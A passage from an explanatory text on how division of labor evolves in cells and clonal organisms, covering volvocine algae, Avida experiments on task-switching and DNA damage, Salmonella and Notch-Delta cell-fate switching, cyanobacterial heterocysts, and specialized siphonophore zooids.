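| *Volvox rousseletii* | About 2,000 to 14,000 | 1 to 16 | For less than a fifth of the colony's asexual life cycle |
| *Volvox carteri* | About 2,000 to 6,000 | About 8 (about 16 in another count) | No, they have no flagella |

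The higher count for *V. carteri* comes from *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution*. Body cells make up about 6 percent of an *Astrephomene* colony and more than 99 percent of a *Volvox* colony. The trend may be partly due to the time division takes. A cell needs five rounds of division to produce 32 cells and eleven to produce about 2,000, so if every cell in a colony divided at once, a larger colony would drift for longer.

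Specialization can also help when reproduction requires a minimum amount of growth. Cooper and colleagues, citing Michod, point out that a volvocine cell must grow to the size of a daughter colony before it can reproduce. Suppose that this takes 32 units of growth and that each of two cells has 32 units to spend before the season ends. If both spend half on growth and half on swimming, neither can reproduce. If one spends everything on growth and the other everything on swimming, they produce one daughter colony and do the same total amount of swimming. The advantage disappears if the season is long enough for both cells to reach 32 units of growth, so the threshold matters only when time or food runs short.

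Gene expression in *V. carteri* fits this account. The reproductive cells specialize in photosynthesis and building cell material, while the swimming cells specialize in moving their flagella and making the jelly-like matrix that holds the colony together.

Anatomy shows that a cell cannot swim and divide at the same time, but the evidence that specializing helped comes from comparing species. That evidence is stronger than a single comparison because cell differentiation evolved at least four separate times within the volvocine algae, according to *Phylotranscriptomics points to multiple independent origins of multicellularity and cellular differentiation*. Repeated evolution in the same direction suggests a shared cause, but it can't show whether that cause was the swimming problem or the start-up cost, since both increase with colony size. Neither requires some cells to be better swimmers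 to begin with.

### The cost of changing jobs

Alternating between jobs works only if switching takes little time and effort. Adam Smith argued that division of labor saves the time lost in switching, as well as improving dexterity. Goldsby's *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (2011) gives the example of a honeybee that switches from foraging to nursing. It has to move from the bottom of the hive to the brood at the top, and its glands have to change so that it can feed the larvae.

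A specialist's advantage depends on how often a generalist switches between kinds of work. Suppose a job takes ten minutes and a switch takes five. A generalist that switches after every job spends 15 minutes on each, so a specialist gets 50 percent more done. If the generalist does ten jobs of one kind before switching, the switch adds half a minute to each, and the specialist's lead shrinks to 5 percent. Cyanobacteria that switch at dusk and dawn do their work in very large batches.

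The losses from switching tasks are hard to isolate in animals, so Goldsby studied them in Avida, a software system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. She put the programs in groups of clones. They could perform nine tasks, each a logical operation such as NOT or NAND with its own pool of resources. Each pool started with 100 units, and in every update (Avida's unit of time) it gained one unit and lost 1 percent of its contents. A program that performed a task collected up to 5 percent of that task's pool, and a group reproduced when it had collected 500 units.

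A group that performed only one task needed about 600 updates to collect that much. The nine pools together started with 900 units, so a group that drew on all of them could reproduce much sooner. Groups therefore did better if they performed a variety of tasks, but the design didn't determine how the programs divided the tasks. Every program could perform all nine, or each could repeat one and leave the rest to its clonemates.

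Goldsby compared groups with no performance penalty for changing tasks to groups with a small or large penalty for each change. She ran each condition 50 times, starting from programs that could perform only NOT. Each run lasted 200,000 updates, followed by 1,000 updates without new mutations to clear out recent harmful ones.

She measured division of labor as mutual information, which is how much you learn about a task from knowing which individual is doing it. It is low if every individual does every task or if they all do the same one, and high if each does a different one.

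In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor* (2012), Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues found that low switching costs led to generalists that each performed many types of tasks, while higher costs led to specialists that performed only one. Some specialists also passed their results to other members, which used them as building blocks for more complex tasks. One such colony could perform seven types of tasks, but its members could perform only one when placed alone. Under high switching costs, individuals often lost the ability to do tasks without other group members.

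The experimenters changed only the penalty for switching tasks, so this is a direct test of its effect, which is rare in this field. The programs didn't improve with practice, so skill cannot explain the result. But the experimenters invented the penalty, and the test doesn't show how large such penalties are in a cell or an ant. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* supports the main point with a different model, in which workers start a task when the stimulus for it passes some level. Specialists evolved from undifferentiated workers when changing tasks took time. These workers came to differ in the genes that influence their choice of task, so the model doesn't explain how clones would specialize. Specialists also evolved in some cases without any direct benefit from specializing, when selection strongly favored an uneven spread of workers across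 tasks.

### Work that damages the worker

Some jobs harm whoever does them. If a job might be fatal, an individual can lose less by doing it last. Goldsby's dissertation includes Avida experiments in which performing a task could kill the program. In one set, colonies had to perform each of three tasks 250 times, with a 0, 7 or 15 percent risk of death per performance, depending on the task. The programs evolved to do the safest task first and the riskiest last, though some of the differences in timing weren't statistically significant. In a simpler version with two tasks, the programs in one group performed the safe task and copied themselves, repeated that sequence, and then performed the risky task until it killed them.

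Doing the two jobs at different times helps less if the damage is to the genome and accumulates over a working life. Michod and Bendich proposed that bodies have separate germ cells for this reason. Mitochondria and chloroplasts produce reactive forms of oxygen that can damage DNA, so an organism can protect its genetic information by keeping some cells less active while others do the work. *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea in Avida.

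A short calculation shows why returns accelerate here. Suppose that two cells have some damaging work to share, and that a cell which does half of it has a probability *x* of keeping its genome intact. If they share the work equally, the expected number of intact genomes is 2*x*. If one cell does everything, its genome survives with probability *x*², and the other's is certain to survive, so the expected number is 1 + *x*². The difference is

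(1 + *x*²) − 2*x* = (1 − *x*)²,

which is positive whenever the work does any damage. With *x* = 0.47, equal sharing leaves 0.94 intact genomes on average and unequal sharing leaves 1.22. Once a cell's genome is already damaged, further damage costs the group little.

The experiment had 400 groups of up to 25 cells, each group grown from a single cell. The cells performed the same kind of logic tasks for resources. The NOT task was harmless, but each time a cell performed any of the other eight tasks, every instruction in its program had a set probability of mutating. A cell could also execute an instruction that permanently barred it and its descendants from founding a new group. When a group had collected enough resources, one of its eligible cells, chosen at random, founded a new group. The researchers did 30 runs with a mutation probability of zero and 30 at each of five levels between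 0.0000075 and 0.075.

Specialization peaked when each damaging task had a 0.00075 probability of mutating each instruction in a cell's program, or about one new mutation for every 13 tasks in a program of 100 instructions. At that probability, an average of 71.6 percent of cells had barred themselves from reproducing. These body cells did 99 percent of the damaging work, averaging 64 tasks each against 0.6 for germ cells. Few cells gave up reproduction at the lowest mutation probability. The proportion also fell at the two highest, because a single damaging task could ruin a program and groups couldn't take the first steps toward specializing.

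The researchers traced the ancestry of the groups that had evolved at 0.00075. In every run, the cells first came to share the work unequally while all of them could still reproduce, and the hard-working cells stopped reproducing only later. The calculation above suggests why each step would help. If one of the two cells is picked at random to found the next group, its genome is intact 47 percent of the time when they share the work equally and 61 percent of the time when one cell does all the work. If the working cell also stops reproducing, the founder's genome is always intact.

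In a control run at the same mutation probability, the researchers moved the damage from each task to whichever eligible cell had the least, so that no eligible cell could stay undamaged while another worked. Only 6.4 percent of cells gave up reproduction. This is good evidence that unequal damage is what led cells to give it up.

In a second comparison, the researchers measured what groups gained from body cells. They made each successive task more damaging than the last and let cells give up reproduction in only one of two sets of runs. Body cells evolved in 27 of the 30 runs that allowed them, and 24 of those 27 evolved to perform the most damaging task. Only 3 of 30 runs without body cells did so, and those 3 performed it about a fifth as often.

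One drawback was that groups with body cells aged faster. Late in life they collected resources at about 18 percent of their early rate, compared with 40 percent for groups that couldn't evolve body cells. When the researchers disabled the barring instruction in some cells, these cheaters spread at first, because damaged cells could again become founders. They later died out, because the groups they founded were more likely to pass on damaging mutations.

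Goldsby and colleagues measured the advantage in cells that began with the same program, so no cell started out better at dirty work than another. But they set the damage themselves, and they claim only that it is enough to produce germ and soma, which may also have other causes. The evidence from living organisms is more circumstantial. Insect queens can live around a hundred times as long as workers, and foraging flight raises a bee's metabolism and so its production of reactive oxygen. Both facts fit the hypothesis, but queens and workers differ in many other ways.

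In the soil bacterium *Streptomyces coelicolor*, the damage comes before the work instead of after it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) report in *Antibiotic production in Streptomyces is organized by a division of labor* that some cells in a colony undergo large deletions and duplications in their chromosome. These cells secrete more antibiotics, and a greater variety of them, but are less fit. *Integrating perspectives in actinomycete research* reports that up to 2 percent of cells in a colony grown from one spore mutate this way, losing up to 1,000 genes. The mutants form spores poorly, and each suppresses a different range of competitors.

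Antibiotics and spores compete for the same energy and materials, according to *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis*, so a cell that has nearly lost the ability to make spores gives up little by making antibiotics. That would be an accelerating return like the one in the Avida experiment, but this is an inference. *Genetic Network Architecture and Environmental Cues Drive Spatial Organization* describes how colonies also separate the two jobs without mutation, making spores in some zones and antibiotics in others. The mutants must therefore add something that ordinary specialized cells don't, plausibly their variety of antibiotics.

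Zhang, Shitut and colleagues (2022), in *Mutational meltdown of putative microbial altruists in Streptomyces coelicolor colonies*, write that this division of labor raises the colony's fitness. They also followed mutant lineages through 25 rounds of transfer from spore to spore and found that the mutants went into mutational meltdown, a decline that normal cells did not undergo. So researchers have measured both the extra antibiotics and the harm to the cells. But comparing normal cells with mutants gives only two points on the return curve, which is too few to show its shape.

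The mutants differ genetically from the other cells, but their mutations arise inside a colony that began as a clone. The mutants' share rises as the colony grows and ages, according to *Factors that influence the caste ratio in a bacterial division of labour*, which draws on counts from hundreds of colonies.

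## How cells with one genome take different roles

Most specialized cells in a clone have the same DNA as the cells around them, unlike the mutants in a *Streptomyces* colony. They come to differ through a similar sequence of events in bacteria, algae and animals. The cells start with slightly different contents or surroundings. Processes inside or between the cells enlarge that difference until each cell settles into one of a few states, and other processes keep it there after the original difference has disappeared.

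### How a small difference grows

A cell controls its genes largely through transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA near a gene and make the cell read it more or less often. A cell may contain only a few copies of a protein that controls an important response, so some cells can end up with none by chance. *Genetic and epigenetic engines of diversity in pathogenic microbes* gives the example of Ada, a protein with which *E. coli* detects one kind of DNA damage. A cell makes about one copy per division, and at any moment 20 to 30 percent of cells have none. Those cells cannot respond to the damage until they happen to make a copy, while cells that already have one respond quickly.

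Differences like this usually fade as cells make new protein and lose the old. They can grow instead if the protein is part of a positive feedback loop, a chain of effects through which an increase in the protein leads to a further increase.

Suppose a transcription factor switches on its own gene. A cell containing *x* units of the factor makes 2.5*x*²/(1 + *x*²) units an hour and loses *x* units an hour, so production equals loss when *x* is 0, 0.5 or 2. A cell with 0.4 units makes 0.34 an hour and loses 0.4, so the amount falls toward 0. A cell with 0.6 units makes 0.66 an hour and loses 0.6, so the amount rises toward 2. The two cells start 0.2 units apart and end up with the gene off in one and on in the other. Biologists call such a system bistable because it has two stable states.

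### Random switching in *Salmonella*

A dividing cell shares its contents unevenly between its two daughters, and the imbalance can grow until the daughters behave differently. The *Salmonella* cells that invade the gut wall come to differ from their siblings in this way, according to ETH Zurich (2008), which described work by its biologists Martin Ackermann and Wolf-Dietrich Hardt with the mathematician Michael Doebeli.

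The invaders build a needle-like apparatus that injects proteins into the cells of the gut lining. *The Cost of Virulence* (Sturm, Heinemann and colleagues, 2011) describes a network of transcription factors, including HilA, HilC and HilD, in which linked positive feedback loops set a threshold for switching on the apparatus and then amplify its production. The researchers added a gene for a fluorescent protein that lights up in cells making the apparatus, and about 20 percent of cells lit up in a normal culture. When they made cells overproduce any one of the three transcription factors, the share rose to 80 to 100 percent. Cells without the gene for HilA stayed dark.

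Chance determines which cells switch on, but conditions affect how many do. As a culture aged, the share of cells with the apparatus rose from under 10 to about 60 percent. Sturm and colleagues estimated that cells switched on at a rate of 0.28 per hour after three and a half hours and 0.54 per hour after five and a half, so a cell's chance of switching on within the next hour rose from about 24 to 42 percent. They suggest that falling oxygen, dwindling nutrients or accumulating waste could be the trigger.

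The share rose even though these cells grow more slowly. Under the microscope, they grew at 0.90 per hour, compared with 1.30 for the others, so they doubled every 46 minutes instead of every 32. Most of this slowdown seems to come from the injected proteins. Mutants lacking most of the genes for the apparatus still split into a slow-growing and a fast-growing group, but mutants lacking most of the injected proteins formed a single group that grew at 1.10 per hour.

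Slow growth is a small loss compared with death in the gut wall. A gene that made every carrier invade would disappear when they died. A gene for invasion can persist only if some carriers stay behind and benefit, and random switching makes this possible without genetic differences or signals between cells. Ackermann and colleagues added that cells with a higher chance of sacrificing themselves must, on average, be in groups that receive more of the benefit. This can happen when a few founders colonize each gut, because the survivors near a self-sacrificing cell are then likely to carry the same gene.

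Chance also gives a reliable proportion of helpers if the group is large. If each cell becomes a helper with probability 0.1, the probability that a group of n cells has no helper is 0.9^n, which is 35 percent for 10 cells and about 0.003 percent for 100. The proportion also varies less among large groups than among small ones. In a population of a million cells, each with a one-in-four chance of becoming an invader, the share of invaders almost always falls between 24.8 and 25.2 percent.

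About a quarter of the *Salmonella* in the gut of infected mice make the invasion apparatus, according to *Teamwork against mutant free riders* (2013), an account from Eawag, the Swiss water-research institute that took part in the work. Diard, Garcia and colleagues (2013) studied what the other three-quarters contribute in *Stabilization of cooperative virulence by the expression of an avirulent phenotype*. During an infection, fast-growing mutants arise that have permanently lost the ability to invade. These mutants increased only slowly when the infection began with normal *Salmonella*. When it began with a strain altered to have fewer non-invading cells, the mutants spread faster, the inflammation ended early and the gut soon cleared the bacteria.

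Growth rates measured in culture suggest why switching on only some cells helps a strain resist defectors. A strain with a quarter of its cells switched on grows at an average of 1.2 per hour, 0.1 slower than a defector, while a strain with every cell switched on would be 0.4 slower. The non-invading cells grow as fast as defectors and can still produce invaders in the next host. Computer simulations by the same team found that the natural ratio of one invader to three non-invaders protects best against defectors, Eawag reports. That agreement is encouraging, but the mouse experiments compared only two strains, so they could not identify the best ratio.

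### Signals between neighbors

In an animal embryo, a patch of cells may need to produce specialists at regular intervals, which random switching cannot do. Many animal tissues do this by lateral inhibition, in which a cell that starts to take on a role stops its neighbors from taking it. In fruit flies, for example, lateral inhibition leaves single bristle-forming cells surrounded by ordinary skin cells.

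The best-known version uses two proteins on the cell surface, Delta and Notch. Delta on one cell activates Notch on a cell that touches it, and active Notch reduces the second cell's own supply of Delta. Monk (2011), in *Spatial Models*, lists two transcription factors that act in between, one that represses genes and one that promotes the specialized role. Notch signaling raises the level of the repressor, which shuts down the second factor, and the cell then makes less Delta. A cell that receives a strong signal therefore sends a weak one, and its neighbor, receiving less, makes more Delta. Because the two cells inhibit each other, they form a positive feedback loop.

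J. R. Collier and colleagues turned this into equations in 1996. For two cells that touch only each other, the equations for cell 1 are

d*N*₁/d*t* = *F*(*D*₂) − *N*₁

d*D*₁/d*t* = ν × [*G*(*N*₁) − *D*₁],

and those for cell 2 are the same with the numbers swapped. *N* is the level of Notch activity and *D* is the level of Delta activity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *F* rises with the neighbor's Delta and *G* falls as the cell's own Notch rises. The subtracted terms represent decay, and ν sets how fast Delta changes compared with Notch. In a larger tissue, the average Delta of all the neighbors replaces *D*₂. A convenient choice of functions is *F*(*D*) = *D*²/(0.01 + *D*²) and *G*(*N*) = 1/(1 + 100*N*²).

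With these functions, two identical cells settle at a Delta level of about 0.074 each. In the table, one cell starts slightly above that level and the other slightly below. In each round, a cell's Notch adjusts fully to its neighbor's Delta, and then its own Delta adjusts to its Notch. In the real equations, the levels change smoothly but reach the same end state.

| Round | Notch, cell 1 | Notch, cell 2 | Delta, cell 1 | Delta, cell 2 |
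|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.329 | 0.390 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.417 | 0.117 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.576 | 0.162 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.724 | 0.617 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.974 | 0.897 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.010 |

Near the balanced state, each round multiplies the difference in Delta by about 2.4. If *F* and *G* were flat enough to make that factor less than 1, any difference would shrink and the cells would stay alike. Besides strong enough feedback, the cells need some initial difference, because two cells that start exactly equal stay equal in the equations. The University of Oxford's *Pattern formation by lateral inhibition with Feedback*, which summarizes the model, describes how small random fluctuations provide that difference, which the feedback then amplifies. In a sheet of six-sided cells, this produces a fine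 pattern in which cells with high Delta and low Notch activity take the primary role and cells with low Delta and high Notch activity take the secondary one. The course chapter *Lateral Inhibition* calls this spontaneous symmetry breaking because the pattern forms among equivalent cells without any outside cue.

Chance plays a smaller part here than in *Salmonella*. It influences which of the two cells ends up with high Delta, while the signals ensure that only one does.

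Filaments of cyanobacteria use a spreading signal to space out their nitrogen-capturing cells, called heterocysts. In *Anabaena*, a transcription factor called HetR switches on its own gene and starts turning a cell into a heterocyst. HetR also makes the cell produce a small protein called PatS. A fragment of PatS spreads along the filament and blocks HetR in other cells, which keeps nearby cells from becoming heterocysts too.

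The same mechanism can add heterocysts as the filament grows. Suppose each heterocyst produces inhibitor at level 1, the level falls by 30 percent with each cell along the filament, and a cell starts to change when the total reaching it drops below 0.3. With nine ordinary cells between two heterocysts, the middle one is five cells from each and receives 2 × 0.7⁵ = 0.34, so it does not change. When divisions add a tenth cell, the two in the middle each receive 0.7⁵ + 0.7⁶ = 0.29. One develops faster, blocks the other and becomes a heterocyst, leaving gaps of four and five cells that will lengthen as the cells divide.

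Fixed nitrogen, which also spreads from heterocysts, could in principle serve as the cue. Cooper and colleagues suggest two reasons why the filaments use a dedicated signal instead: cells can release it before they start capturing nitrogen, and temporary changes in the nitrogen level of the surrounding water don't distort it.

### Position and unequal division

Cells can also differ because of where they are. A fruit fly mother deposits the instructions for a transcription factor called Bicoid at one end of the egg. The protein spreads from there, so its concentration falls along the length of the embryo, and different concentrations switch on different genes. Cell nuclei near the source start forming the head, while those further away form other parts. A gradient like this gives cells roles without any exchange between them, but something has to set it up, in this case the mother.

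Cells can also become different by dividing unequally. *Salmonella* daughters receive unequal contents by accident, whereas in the alga *Volvox carteri* unequal division is part of normal development. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* (Gavrilets, 2010) describes the genes involved. The *gls* genes cause some embryonic cells to divide unequally, producing a few large cells and many small ones. In the small cells, *regA* suppresses reproduction, so they become swimming body cells. In the large cells, the *lag* genes suppress the features of body cells, so they become reproductive cells.

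A cell's size determines whether it becomes a body cell or a reproductive cell. Only cells smaller than about 8 micrometers across when the embryo stops dividing switch on *regA*. This gene codes for a transcription factor that probably keeps the cell from building the chloroplasts it would need to grow, so a body cell never reaches the size at which it could reproduce. In mutants without working *gls* genes, every cell divides equally, so all the cells end up small and become body cells.

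Unequal division came late in the evolution of *Volvox* and its relatives, so earlier species must have used another cue. Gavrilets modeled how cells could evolve to respond to such a cue. His colonies started with identical cells, each with one gene that raised survival but lowered fertility and another that did the reverse. He assumed that an existing difference, such as being in the inner or outer layer of the colony, divided the cells into two groups. Regulatory genes could then evolve to suppress the survival gene in one group and the fertility gene in the other.

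In Gavrilets's simulations, some colonies never evolved a response to the positional cue and others evolved a partial one. Complete separation into germ and soma evolved when suppressing genes reduced fitness only slightly, mutations were frequent and the trade-off between survival and fertility was steep. Under those conditions, it could evolve in less than a million generations. Colony size made little difference in the model, though among real volvocine algae larger colonies are more specialized. Gavrilets suggests that small colonies may not contain a gradient strong enough for genes to respond to. The model therefore shows that cells with the same genes can evolve to respond to a difference in position, but it doesn't explain how that difference arises.

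### How a role lasts, and how it can be reversed

A feedback loop can preserve a cell's state after the trigger has gone. In the earlier example of a transcription factor that switches on its own gene, a cell with the gene fully on contains 2 units of the factor. If something halves that amount, the cell makes 1.25 units an hour and loses 1, so the amount climbs back toward 2. The gene shuts off only if the amount falls below 0.5, a loss of more than three-quarters. An off cell can likewise stay off after a small disturbance.

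*Salmonella* seems to keep its state in this way, at least over several generations. Sturm and colleagues never saw a cell switch off the invasion apparatus in their cultures, so they left that possibility out of their mathematical model. According to Eawag, cells can switch in both directions, but its example is of cells switching on. Switching off may be rare, or may need conditions that the cultures lacked.

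Animal and plant cells have another form of memory. Their DNA is wound around proteins called histones, forming chromatin. Small chemical tags on the DNA or the histones, known as chromatin marks, influence whether the cell can read a gene. Some marks survive cell division because enzymes copy them. Where the old DNA strand carries a methyl group, a small carbon-based tag, an enzyme adds a matching one to the new strand. A liver cell therefore produces more liver cells years after the embryo's signals have disappeared.

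None of this removes the unused genes, so a role can sometimes be undone. In *Volvox* mutants without a working *regA*, the small cells develop into body cells and swim normally at first, then grow, lose their flagella and divide to form new colonies. A body cell thus keeps the ability to reproduce, which *regA* normally suppresses. A developing heterocyst can revert to an ordinary cell if nitrogen becomes available early enough, but a mature one can no longer divide.

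In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka reversed the specialization of skin-type cells from mice. They began with 24 genes that are important in embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body, and found that four of them were enough to give the mouse cells similar abilities. All four code for transcription factors. The result fits the idea of a feedback loop, since raising the levels of these proteins can push a cell past a threshold into a different stable state, which its own genes then maintain. Far fewer than one cell in a hundred changed, which suggests that chromatin marks and the existing loops strongly resist the change.

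### Random or coordinated roles

Random roles can do better than generalists only when returns accelerate, but where specialists already exist, natural selection might favor either chance or coordination. Cooper and colleagues compared the two in their 2022 paper, using clonal groups of *n* cells in which each cell is a sterile helper or a reproducer. A reproducer leaves *b* offspring without help and *h* × *P* more if a proportion *P* of the group helps. The group's output per cell is

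(1 − *P*) × (*b* + *hP*).

The output is highest when *P* = (*h* − *b*)/(2*h*). That is half the group if reproducers can't reproduce without help (*b* = 0), and a third if *h* is three times *b*.

A coordinated group always has the best proportion of helpers but pays for its signals. In a random group, each cell becomes a helper with probability *p*, set equal to that best proportion, so the actual proportion varies around it with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. On average, this costs the group *h* times the variance. As a share of the best output, the loss is

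(*h* − *b*) / (*n*(*h* + *b*)),

and coordination has the higher fitness if its extra cost, also as a share, is smaller than this. When help is essential, the formula reduces to 1/*n*. A pair of cells loses half its output by choosing at random, as in the coin-toss example. Ten cells lose 10 percent and 100 cells lose 1 percent, so in large groups even cheap signals can cost more than they gain. If *h* is three times *b*, all these losses are half as large.

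Signaling probably also takes more resources as groups grow. Signals between cells travel slowly and become diluted over distance, as *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* points out. If so, large groups benefit less from coordination and need more resources to achieve it.

Cooper and colleagues then simulated growing filaments of cyanobacteria, where helpers feed only the reproducers near them. The simulations began with filaments whose cells took roles at random. Cells could then evolve to release a signal and respond to it, but signaling reduced the nitrogen they captured and delayed their specialization. They evolved more signaling when the surrounding water contained little nitrogen and when captured nitrogen didn't spread far. In these conditions, each reproducer depends on a handful of nearby helpers, so the effective group is small even in a long filament.

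Helpers in random filaments also formed clumps, which they could not break up because they cannot divide. Those in the middle of a clump were too far from any reproducer to feed it. Coordination greatly reduced clumping, and Cooper and colleagues consider this a major reason why coordination evolved in cyanobacteria.

*Salmonella* differs on each of these points. Its cells can reproduce without the inflammation, the benefit reaches the whole population in the gut, and the cells don't stay in a fixed arrangement where clumps could build up. Specialization by chance is also likely in the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Some of its cells secrete enzymes that break down protein for the whole population to absorb, but these helpers can still reproduce, so having too many of them does little harm.

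Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because *Volvox carteri* and the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* coordinate their roles in groups of thousands of cells or more. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a *Volvox* colony needs its flagella evenly spread over its surface to swim, so the arrangement of body cells matters even when chance alone would produce the right number of them.

In groups that aren't clones, coordination has less to offer. Liu and colleagues used a similar model with several unrelated founders, whose descendants signal only within their own lineage. They let ε stand for the share of a reproducer's greatest possible output that depends on help, so that ε = 1 means help is essential. Coordination can spread among cells that take roles at random if

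ε > θ*n* / (θ*n*(1 − *q*) + *q*),

where θ is the cost of signaling and *q* is the proportion of helpers that the random cells have evolved. If θ*n* is 1 or more, coordination can never spread. With a signaling cost of 2.5 percent, that happens in groups of 40 cells or more.

Relatedness acts through *q*, because cells evolve to help less when the benefits go to unrelated cells. In a group of 20 cells with the same 2.5 percent cost, coordination can spread in a clone if ε is above 0.75, but with four unrelated founders ε has to be above 0.91. When fewer cells help, there is less to gain from getting their number exactly right. Signalling also benefits the whole group, and Liu and colleagues point out that a lineage whose cells choose roles at random can avoid the cost of signalling while other lineages bear it.

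In both models, groups coordinate perfectly or not at all, so Liu and colleagues also simulated groups with partial coordination. Each cell had some probability of learning the intended role of each other member. All cells began as would-be reproducers. One at a time, randomly chosen cells compared the share of would-be helpers among the members they could observe with the share they aimed for, and chose their intended role accordingly. Both the probability of learning another member's role and the share each cell aimed for could evolve.

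After 100,000 generations, many groups had settled on intermediate levels of coordination, whether they had started with none or with complete coordination. Coordination was lower in groups with lower relatedness. Its level varied more between runs than the proportion of helpers did, because signaling reduced fitness only slightly and selection on it was weak. Coordination can therefore evolve gradually from random role assignment, and a real species may well use both.

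Liu and colleagues apply this prediction to living microbes. The clearest cases of coordination, *Volvox* and *Anabaena*, are clonal, while many species that appear to take roles at random probably live in genetically mixed groups. Liu and colleagues list the slime mold *D. discoideum* among the species that interact in mixed groups, but its fruiting bodies are nearly clonal. Cooper and colleagues classify it as coordinated, though they allow that chance may play a part early on, so it still fits the prediction. Liu and colleagues call their conclusions speculative until someone compares relatedness and the way cells take roles across many more species.

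## Specialized bodies in clonal colonies, from siphonophores to flatworms

Whole bodies can divide labor as cells do. In siphonophores and moss animals, small animal bodies bud from one another and stay joined. In some aphids, wasps and flatworms, the clone consists of separate animals, some of which become soldiers. The best evidence that such specialists benefit their clone comes from flatworms, because researchers counted the offspring of groups with many and few soldiers. For the other animals, much of the evidence is the specialists' appearance and their behavior when an enemy arrives.

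### How a siphonophore colony grows

A siphonophore starts as one fertilized egg. The larva develops a first feeding zooid at one end and, in many species, a gas-filled float at the other. New zooids then bud from a lengthening stem, which carries the older ones toward the rear, as *Morphology and development of the Portuguese man of war, Physalia physalis* describes. A zooid's position along the stem therefore roughly indicates its age.

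*Nanomia*, a slender siphonophore common off California, has two growth zones. The one near the front produces swimming zooids, and the one behind them produces the zooids that feed, digest, protect and reproduce. *Stem cells in Nanomia bijuga (Siphonophora)* tracked five genes that are active in undifferentiated cells. All five were active at the tip of the front growth zone and in the youngest swimming buds, but none were in older swimming zooids. A swimming zooid therefore seems to lose its undifferentiated cells as it matures, which would leave it little ability to become anything else.

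The zooids evolved from the two body forms that jellyfish and their relatives alternate between, the polyp (a tube with a mouth) and the medusa (a swimming bell). Feeding zooids are modified polyps, each usually with a mouth and one long stinging tentacle. Palpons, which help digest food and move it around, are polyps too. Swimming zooids are medusae that never leave the colony and push it along by squeezing out water. The zooids that make eggs and sperm are also medusae. Many species also have bracts, gelatinous shields that cover the other zooids.

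Only a siphonophore's feeding zooids can eat. All the zooids share one gut cavity, so digested food reaches the swimming, protective and reproductive zooids through the stem. The Portuguese man-of-war, *Physalia physalis*, also divides the work of feeding between two kinds of zooid. Its feeding zooids have a mouth but no tentacle, so separate zooids, which have tentacles but cannot eat, catch fish for them.

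### Budding order and zooid type

Dunn and Wagner note in *The evolution and development of colony-level organization in the Siphonophora (Cnidaria, Hydrozoa)* that siphonophore zooids are more specialized than those of any other colonial animal and that each species arranges them in its own precise pattern. The pattern comes from budding. In many species, a single bud divides into several, which become one group of zooids. The growth zone repeats this process, so the same group recurs along the stem. A bud's place in the sequence usually predicts what it will become.

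A zooid's place in the sequence is such a good guide that biologists have used it to name zooids. In *Agalma elegans*, most palpons sit at the base of a feeding zooid, but one enlarged palpon sits apart. In a 2006 study of budding, Dunn and Wagner identified this palpon as the last member of its group and called it the B-palpon. In most siphonophores, the last member is the feeding zooid.

In *Evolution of Gene Expression across Species and Specialized Zooids in Siphonophora*, Munro, Zapata and colleagues (2022) checked whether the B-palpon is a distinct type. They dissected zooids from seven siphonophore species and measured the activity of each gene. In three species, they compared pairs of zooids that biologists had distinguished by position or appearance.

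| Species | Zooids compared | Genes more active in the first | Genes more active in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physalia physalis* | Tentacle zooid and feeding zooid | 976 | 606 |
| *Bargmannia elongata* | White feeding zooid and yellow feeding zooid | 8 | 36 |
| *Agalma elegans* | B-palpon and ordinary palpon | 1 | 2 |

The man-of-war's tentacle and feeding zooids differ in form, work and gene activity, including which venom genes they use. Of the probable toxin genes, 46 are distinctively active in the tentacle zooid and 59 in the feeding zooid, which also makes digestive enzymes. In *Bargmannia*, the yellow feeding zooids are larger and darker than the white ones and appear only as the seventh to tenth along the stem, but the two differ little in gene activity. The B-palpon and the ordinary palpon are also nearly the same. Munro and colleagues conclude that location in the colony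 is not enough to make a new zooid type.

Budding order therefore predicts a zooid's type, though not every position has its own type. The evidence is also descriptive. To show that a bud's position causes its role, researchers would have to move or remove buds and see whether the others change, which is difficult because siphonophores are hard to collect and harder to keep alive.

### Same genes, different use

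Siebert, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Gene Expression in the Siphonophore Nanomia bijuga (Cnidaria)*, made an early comparison of this kind. They took young feeding zooids and young swimming zooids from each of three wild colonies. Nobody had yet sequenced the genome, so they assembled 19,925 stretches of gene sequence to compare against. Of these, 3,558 differed in activity between the two zooid types by the most sensitive of three methods, and 931 differed by all three.

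Several stretches can belong to one gene, so these are not counts of genes. The differences do come from the type of zooid. The three colonies had different genes and histories, but zooids of the same type were much more alike across colonies than zooids of different types were within a colony.

The researchers then stained whole zooids to see where one of the genes with strongly differing activity was switched on. The gene, which resembles a collagen gene of the freshwater polyp *Hydra*, was active only at the base of the feeding zooids, where stinging capsules form, and inactive in the swimming zooids.

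Ahuja, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Siphonophore genome structure and the evolution of functional specialization*, have since sequenced the genome of the Californian species. They call it *Nanomia septata* because biologists have split it from *N. bijuga*, the name the earlier studies used. They found 26,323 genes and reanalyzed Munro and colleagues' *Nanomia* measurements. The activity of 3,816 genes, about one in seven, differed among zooids or their stages of growth, and all but 34 of these genes stood out in a single zooid type.

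Ahuja and colleagues also looked for unusual features of the genome that might explain such extreme specialization. The species has 60 homeobox genes, a family that helps lay out animal bodies, while related animals with far less specialized zooids have 60 to 80. Genes with similar activity across zooids were not clustered on the chromosomes either, except for some active in male reproductive zooids. A siphonophore seems to produce specialized zooids by using an ordinary set of genes in different ways. However, the search covered only a few gene families, and the researchers say their conservative list of genes may be incomplete.

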